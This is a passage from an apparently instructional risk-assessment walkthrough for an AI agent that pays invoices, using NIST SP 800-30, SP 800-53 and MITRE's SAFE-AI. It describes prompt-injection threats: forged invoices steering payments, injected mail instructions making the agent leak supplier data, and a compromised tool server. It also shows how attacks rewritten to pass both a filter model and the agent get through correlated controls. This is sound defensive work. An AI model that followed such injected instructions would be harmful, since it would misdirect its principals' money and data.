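The head of finance assigns a range of losses to each impact level. A loss below €2,500 is Very Low, up to €25,000 Low, up to €250,000 Moderate, up to €2.5 million High, and anything larger Very High.

### The register for the weak design

The assessor lists the losses the company most wants to avoid, then goes through the example threat events in NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*. Several fit an agent well, although they long predate agents. One is an adversary "injecting false but believable data", which describes a forged invoice. Another is an authorized user who exposes critical information by mistake, as a developer does by pasting a key into a chat. None of the accidental examples describes software that pays the same bill twice, so the assessor adds that event.

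| Threat event | Attempt or accident | Harm once begun | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account | Very High | Moderate | High | High | **High** |
| Theft of the bank key | Moderate | Very High | High | High | **High** |
| Mailbox data sent to an outsider | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | **Moderate** |
| Duplicate payments | High | Very High | Very High | Low | **Low** |
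| Compromised tool server | Low | High | Moderate | High | **Moderate** |
| Payment that nobody can trace | Moderate | Very High | High | Moderate | **Moderate** |
| False account in the supplier file | Very High | Moderate | High | Moderate | **Moderate** |
| Late payments because a system stops | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | **Low** |

Anyone can email a false invoice, and one hijacked run could spend the bank's daily limit of €300,000. Stealing the key takes more effort, but the key works for whoever has it. A thief who starts just after a Friday check has five working days before the next one, enough to take €1.5 million at the daily limit.

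The agent can send mail as well as read it under Dana's login, so an injected instruction could make it forward suppliers' prices and bank details. The assessor estimates that warning suppliers and renegotiating prices would cost about €50,000. An attacker is less likely to break into the tool server, but the server's results enter the agent's context in every run, so a break-in could lead to false payments for a week.

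The assessor assumes that the agent pays 1 in 100 invoices twice. That makes 30 duplicates a year, worth €78,000. If suppliers return 90% of the money, the company loses €7,800 a year. That is a Low impact, so the risk is also Low.

A few payments each year are disputed, and with a shared login nobody can tell whether Dana or the agent made them. An audit to settle one dispute might cost €30,000. A false account in the supplier file can cost more, because every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster until the real supplier complains. For the largest supplier, that could be €150,000 in a month. When a system stops, staff can usually pay by hand, so late payments cost little.

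Some organisations remove lesser risks from the register at this point. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Singapore government's framework for agents and applies it to two hypothetical agents. It scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and keeps only risks that reach a minimum on both. For a research agent, with minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of 38 risks remain, and 17 controls address them. For a coding agent, with a minimum of 3 for each, 25 of 48 risks remain.

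This saves work when an organisation has many agents, but it can hide rare but expensive events. With the research agent's minimums, Dana's company would drop the compromised tool server because its likelihood is only 3, even though it could cost €1.5 million. The company has only eight rows, so it keeps them all.

### One likelihood in numbers

For payments to a false account, the assessor also works out the likelihood in numbers. Suppose one message in 10,000 carries an attack on payments, which makes five attempts a year. Suppose also that each attempt has an independent 30% chance of getting money to the attacker. The chance of at least one success in the year is

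1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The 30% is a guess for an agent whose only rules are in its prompt. Success rates in published tests range from below 1% to above 80%, depending on the model and the testers' effort, so copying one would be no safer than guessing. The assessor also tries other values for this reason.

| Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success | Level in this assessment |
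|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 83% | High |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | Low |
| 100 | 2% | 87% | High |

The last column uses a convention specific to this example, because the levels on NIST's scale are ranges of scores, not probabilities. The assessor treats the yearly percentage as a score, so 83% falls in the range from 80 to 95, which is High.

Small changes in the assumptions can move a result into another bin. For example, five attempts a year is an average. If attempts occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or about 78%, which is Moderate. With High impact, the risk would then be Moderate instead of High. The 30% estimate is too uncertain for a difference of five percentage points to matter, so the assessor keeps the higher rating and notes that it is borderline.

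The number of attempts matters much more. If attackers send 100 malicious messages a year, or one in every 500 messages, a 2% success rate is about as dangerous as a 30% rate with five attempts. The standard likelihood table doesn't account for this, because it combines "almost certain to be attempted" with "highly unlikely to do harm" to give Low whether there are five attempts or 100. NIST allows an assessor to consider how often an event will happen if it is almost certain to happen, and the assessor should always do so for an agent that reads strangers' mail.

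### Adding the controls one at a time

The company adds six groups of controls, and the assessor rates every row again after each group. VL, L, M and H stand for Very Low, Low, Moderate and High risk.

| Threat event | Weak design | Own identity | Credential broker | Limited authority | Policy check | Two agents | Approval and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account | H | H | H | M | L | L | L |
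| Theft of the bank key | H | H | M | M | M | M | M |
| Mailbox data sent out | M | M | M | M | M | L | L |
| Duplicate payments | L | L | L | L | VL | VL | VL |
| Compromised tool server | M | M | M | M | L | L | L |
| Untraceable payment | M | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| False account in the supplier file | M | M | M | M | M | M | M |
| Late payments | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |

**Own identity.** The company gives the agent its own login and bank key but at first copies all of Dana's permissions to it. This changes only the risk of an untraceable payment, because the records now show whether the agent or Dana acted.

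**Credential broker.** The key moves out of the configuration file into a broker that only the company's payment service can use. The agent sends its requests to that service with short-lived tokens. A thief has fewer places to find the key, so the chance of theft falls from Moderate to Low. A stolen key would still work and could cost €1.5 million, so the risk falls only to Moderate. The broker has no effect on false payments.

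**Limited authority.** The agent may now pay at most €5,000 at a time and €40,000 a day, and it can't send mail or edit the supplier file. The largest loss from a hijacked run falls from €300,000 to €40,000, but the chance of a hijacking is still 83%. The company had to remove the key from the configuration file before setting these limits. With the key still there, a hijacked agent could have used it to pay through the bank directly, and the limits would not have reduced the largest loss.

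For the compromised tool server, a week's loss falls from €1.5 million to €200,000, but the risk rating stays at Moderate because the matrix gives Moderate risk for both High and Moderate impact when likelihood is Moderate.

**Policy check.** The payment gateway now checks each account against the supplier file and refuses to pay the same invoice number twice. The assessor assumes that 2% of attacks still succeed, perhaps through an error in the policy or a path around the gateway. With five attempts a year, the likelihood falls to 10%, which is Low. Duplicates fall from 30 a year to about three, which still get through because some reminders carry a new number. The yearly loss falls to €780. A compromised tool server can still give the agent false information about an order, but it can't easily send the money to a new account.

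The formula treats the attempts as independent, which may be wrong for the gateway. If the 2% is the chance that the gateway has a flaw that any attacker could use, the yearly chance is also 2%, whether there are five attempts or 100. The assessor assumes independence because it gives the higher figure.

The company splits the agent into a reader and a payer. The reader cannot send data out, so the mailbox risk falls to Low. The split probably also prevents some false payments, but the assessor has no test that shows how many, so the false-payment rating stays at Low.

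Before changing an account, a clerk phones the supplier at a number already on file. The finance staff compare the gateway's log with the bank's records every morning instead of every Friday. They also practise revoking the agent's access.

Clerk approval protects the supplier file less than the company hoped. Suppose fraudsters request 15 false account changes a year and a test shows that clerks approve 10% of such requests. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If the clerks approved only 1%, the chance would be 14%, and the risk would be Low. The clerks would have to refuse about 300 realistic false requests in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the true approval rate was below 1%.

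### Controls that fail together

Suppose the company also adds a filter, a second model that searches incoming mail for attacks. The filter misses 10% of attacks, and the agent's model obeys 20% of them. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 2% of attacks get past both. That is correct only if the two failures are independent. In general,

P(filter misses and agent obeys) = P(filter misses) × P(agent obeys, given that the filter missed).

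The filter and the agent process the same text, so an injected instruction that looks like an ordinary business request may get past the filter for the same reason that the agent follows it. An attacker can also keep rewriting the text until it works on both. If 80% of the attacks that the filter misses work on the agent, 8% of all attacks succeed. In the worst case, every missed attack works and 10% succeed.

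| Relation between the failures | Attacks that get through | Chance of at least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 10% |
| Strongly related | 8% | 34% |
| Agent obeys everything the filter misses | 10% | 41% |

The likelihood is Low in the first case and Moderate in the other two. A company could therefore underestimate its risk by one level even if it measured each control correctly. To avoid this, testers should attack the filter and the agent together and count the attacks that get past both.

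Controls that don't use a model can also fail together.

| One failure | Controls it can defeat |
|---|---|
| A persuasive email | The filter, the agent's model, and the clerk if the approval page repeats the email's claims |
| A false record in the supplier file | The policy check, the paying agent's lookup, and the account shown on the approval page |
| A stolen administrator's login | The policy, the broker, the agent's permissions and perhaps the logs |

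A false supplier record makes false payments more likely. NIST calls such risks coupled and recommends giving them higher priority, so the company should deal with this one before the other Moderate risks.

The daily limit is easier to count as a separate control because it reduces the size of a loss and still works when the model has followed an attacker's instructions or the supplier file is wrong. A limit that the bank enforces is better because an intruder in the company's own systems can't remove it.

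The agent's software, authorization server, broker and gateway must all be running before a payment can go out, so related failures cause less downtime than independent ones. If each component is down for 0.5% of working time and the failures are independent, at least one is down about 2% of the time (1 − 0.995⁴). That is five working days a year, compared with just over one for the agent's software alone. If all four ran on one server and failed only when it did, the total would be lower, but an attacker who took over that server would control all of them.

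The gateway also holds payments to suppliers that really have changed banks, so the likelihood of late payments rises from Low to Moderate. The risk stays Low because late payments still cost little.

### Matching the controls to NIST's catalogue

Auditors and larger customers may ask which controls from SP 800-53 the company has used. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) helps answer this by matching threats to AI systems with controls from that catalogue. The framework comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, models and data, lists controls for each, and describes the risk that may remain.

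The table uses the catalogue's identifiers and SAFE-AI's control names. SAFE-AI adds zeros to the identifiers to make them easier to sort, so AC-3 becomes AC-03-00. The last column compares the assessor's choices with SAFE-AI's.

| Threat event | Control in the design | SP 800-53 controls | Closest threat in SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account | Policy check and two agents | AC-3 Access Enforcement; AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement; AC-24 Access Control Decisions; SI-10 Information Input Validation | Indirect prompt injection, which lists only SI-10 of these |
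| Theft of the bank key | Credential broker | AC-6 Least Privilege; SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest | Sensitive information disclosure, which lists both |
| Mailbox data sent out | Reader with no outward connection | AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement; SC-7 Boundary Protection | Sensitive information disclosure, which lists only AC-4 |
| Duplicate payments | Check on invoice numbers | SI-10 Information Input Validation | Robotic process automation permissions, which lists it |
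| Compromised tool server | Reviewed tools with few permissions | CM-7 Least Functionality; SR-3 Supply Chain Controls and Processes | Insecure plugin design for CM-7, and tool supply chain for SR-3 |
| Untraceable payment | Own identity and protected logs | AU-2 Event Logging; AU-3 Content of Audit Records; AU-9 Protection of Audit Information | No close match |
| False account in the supplier file | Separate clerk and phone call | AC-5 Separation of Duties; SC-37 Out-of-band Channels | Content manipulation, which lists neither |
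| Late payments | Hold payments safely, then pay by hand | SC-5 Denial-of-service Protection; SC-24 Fail in a Known State | Denial of service attack, which lists only SC-5 |

Kressel and colleagues list these controls for indirect prompt injection: least privilege, input validation, monitoring, review of audit records, protection against malicious code and restrictions on who can change the system. They warn that there is a limit to how well these can work, because an injection can come from any data source the company doesn't control. Dana's company relies mainly on AC-3 and AC-24, which apply to the payment request regardless of what the model has read.

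A company that implemented only NIST's baselines, its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, could miss some of the controls in the table. In SAFE-AI's list, AC-24 and SC-37 belong to none of the baselines. AC-24 is the closest match for the decision on each payment, and SC-37 is the closest match for the phone call to the supplier, so the company has to add both itself.

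SAFE-AI lists 100 controls as especially relevant to AI, but the invoice agent needs at least three others from the catalogue: IA-5 (Authenticator Management), which covers managing keys and passwords; IA-9 (Service Identification and Authentication), which covers programs that identify themselves to one another; and AU-10 (Non-repudiation). The omission is understandable because ordinary systems need these controls too, but an assessor who used only the list would miss much of the assessment of the agent's identity and secrets.

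Control names can also be misleading. SI-20 (Tainting) is about planting marked data so that a company can tell when somebody has stolen it, though its name suggests provenance labels. AC-4 is closer to what the labels do.

The company should not follow all of SAFE-AI's advice literally. SAFE-AI recommends fewer permissions and human approval for all actions to prevent agents from having too much power, but having clerks approve every lookup would cause consent fatigue. For documents altered to deceive the software, it suggests spot checks by a person, which would suit the invoice agent better than approval of every action.

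SAFE-AI also includes interview questions for checking whether a control works in practice. For AC-12 (Session Termination), for example, the assessor asks how the system makes sure that AI components stop processing when the user's session ends. Dana's developers may find that the agent keeps paying invoices after she logs out. If they want that, they need to give it a separate, limited grant for that work.

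### The residual risks and the decision

Two risks are still Moderate after all the controls, and the company can reduce the possible loss from each.

The morning check limits a thief with the bank key to about one working day, or €300,000. If the bank also caps payments with that key at €40,000 a day, the possible loss falls to €40,000. The matrix still rates the risk as Moderate, although the company could now lose less than a thirtieth of the original €1.5 million. The head of finance should see both the rating and the possible losses.

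For the supplier file, the company can cap the first payment to a changed account at €5,000 and hold the rest until a second clerk has phoned the supplier at the old number and confirmed that the money arrived. The second clerk must make a new call instead of relying on the first clerk's notes. A clerk may still approve a false account, but the expected loss falls from €150,000 to €5,000, which reduces the impact and the risk to Low.

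| Residual risk | Level | Largest expected loss from one event | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account | Low | €40,000 | Head of finance |
| Theft of the bank key, with the bank's cap | Moderate | €40,000 | Head of finance |
| False account in the supplier file, with the limit on first payments | Low | €5,000 | Head of finance |
| Mailbox data sent out | Low | €50,000 | Head of data protection |
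| Compromised tool server, with the morning check | Low | €40,000 | Heads of finance and IT |

The other three risks are also Low or Very Low, and the head of finance accepts them together. Dana and the developers provide evidence but don't accept the risks, because they want the agent to go live and the losses wouldn't come from their budgets. Kressel and colleagues note that an organisation can also transfer residual risk or manage it through insurance. Before relying on insurance, the company should check whether its policy covers payments that its own software authorised.

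The head of finance also has to consider several losses happening at once. NIST warns that risks an organisation could accept individually can exceed what it can bear if they occur together or repeatedly. An intruder with an administrator's login could steal the key, raise the payment limits and change several suppliers' accounts in the same night. The bank's cap would limit the immediate loss, but finding every false record could take weeks.

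The company decides that the agent may eventually pay up to €5,000 without a clerk, but only to accounts in the supplier file and only with both extra limits in place. For the first three months, the agent drafts payments for a clerk to submit, and testers attack the whole system. Kenney and colleagues recommend testing retries, error messages, redirects, the agent's memory and handoffs between agents, since an attack that fails in the main conversation may work in one of these places.

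The tests should also check the assumed 2% success rate. If 150 varied attempts all fail, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate for attacks of that kind is below 2%. Even one success would be a reason to find out how it happened before the agent starts paying on its own.

### When to assess again

Reassessing everything after each small change would take too long, so the register records which rows each kind of change affects.

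| Change | Rows to assess again |
|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | False payments, mailbox data and duplicates |
| New tool, or a changed tool description | Mailbox data and compromised tool server |
| New permission or higher limit | Every row in which the agent could use it |
| New source of input, such as a supplier website | False payments and mailbox data |
| A clerk approves a false test request | False account in the supplier file |
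| The bank changes its limits or checks | False payments and theft of the key |
| Twelve attacks on payments within a year | False payments |

The last trigger comes from the earlier formula. At a 2% success rate, 11 attempts give a 19.9% chance of at least one success, which is still Low once rounded. Twelve attempts give 21.5%, which is Moderate and raises the risk to Moderate too. The company won't notice every attack, so if it thinks it detects only half of them, it should reassess after detecting six.

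Khoo and colleagues also recommend reviewing the register regularly. Dana's company schedules its first review for the end of the three-month trial and another every year after that.

A new permission needs a review even if it seems unlikely to change a rating. Suppose a manager asks to raise the agent's daily limit from €40,000 to €300,000 to clear a backlog. The impact of a false payment rises from Moderate to High, but with Low likelihood the matrix still gives Low risk. Because the possible loss would be more than seven times as large, the head of finance has to approve the new limit, and the bank's cap on the key should not change until then.
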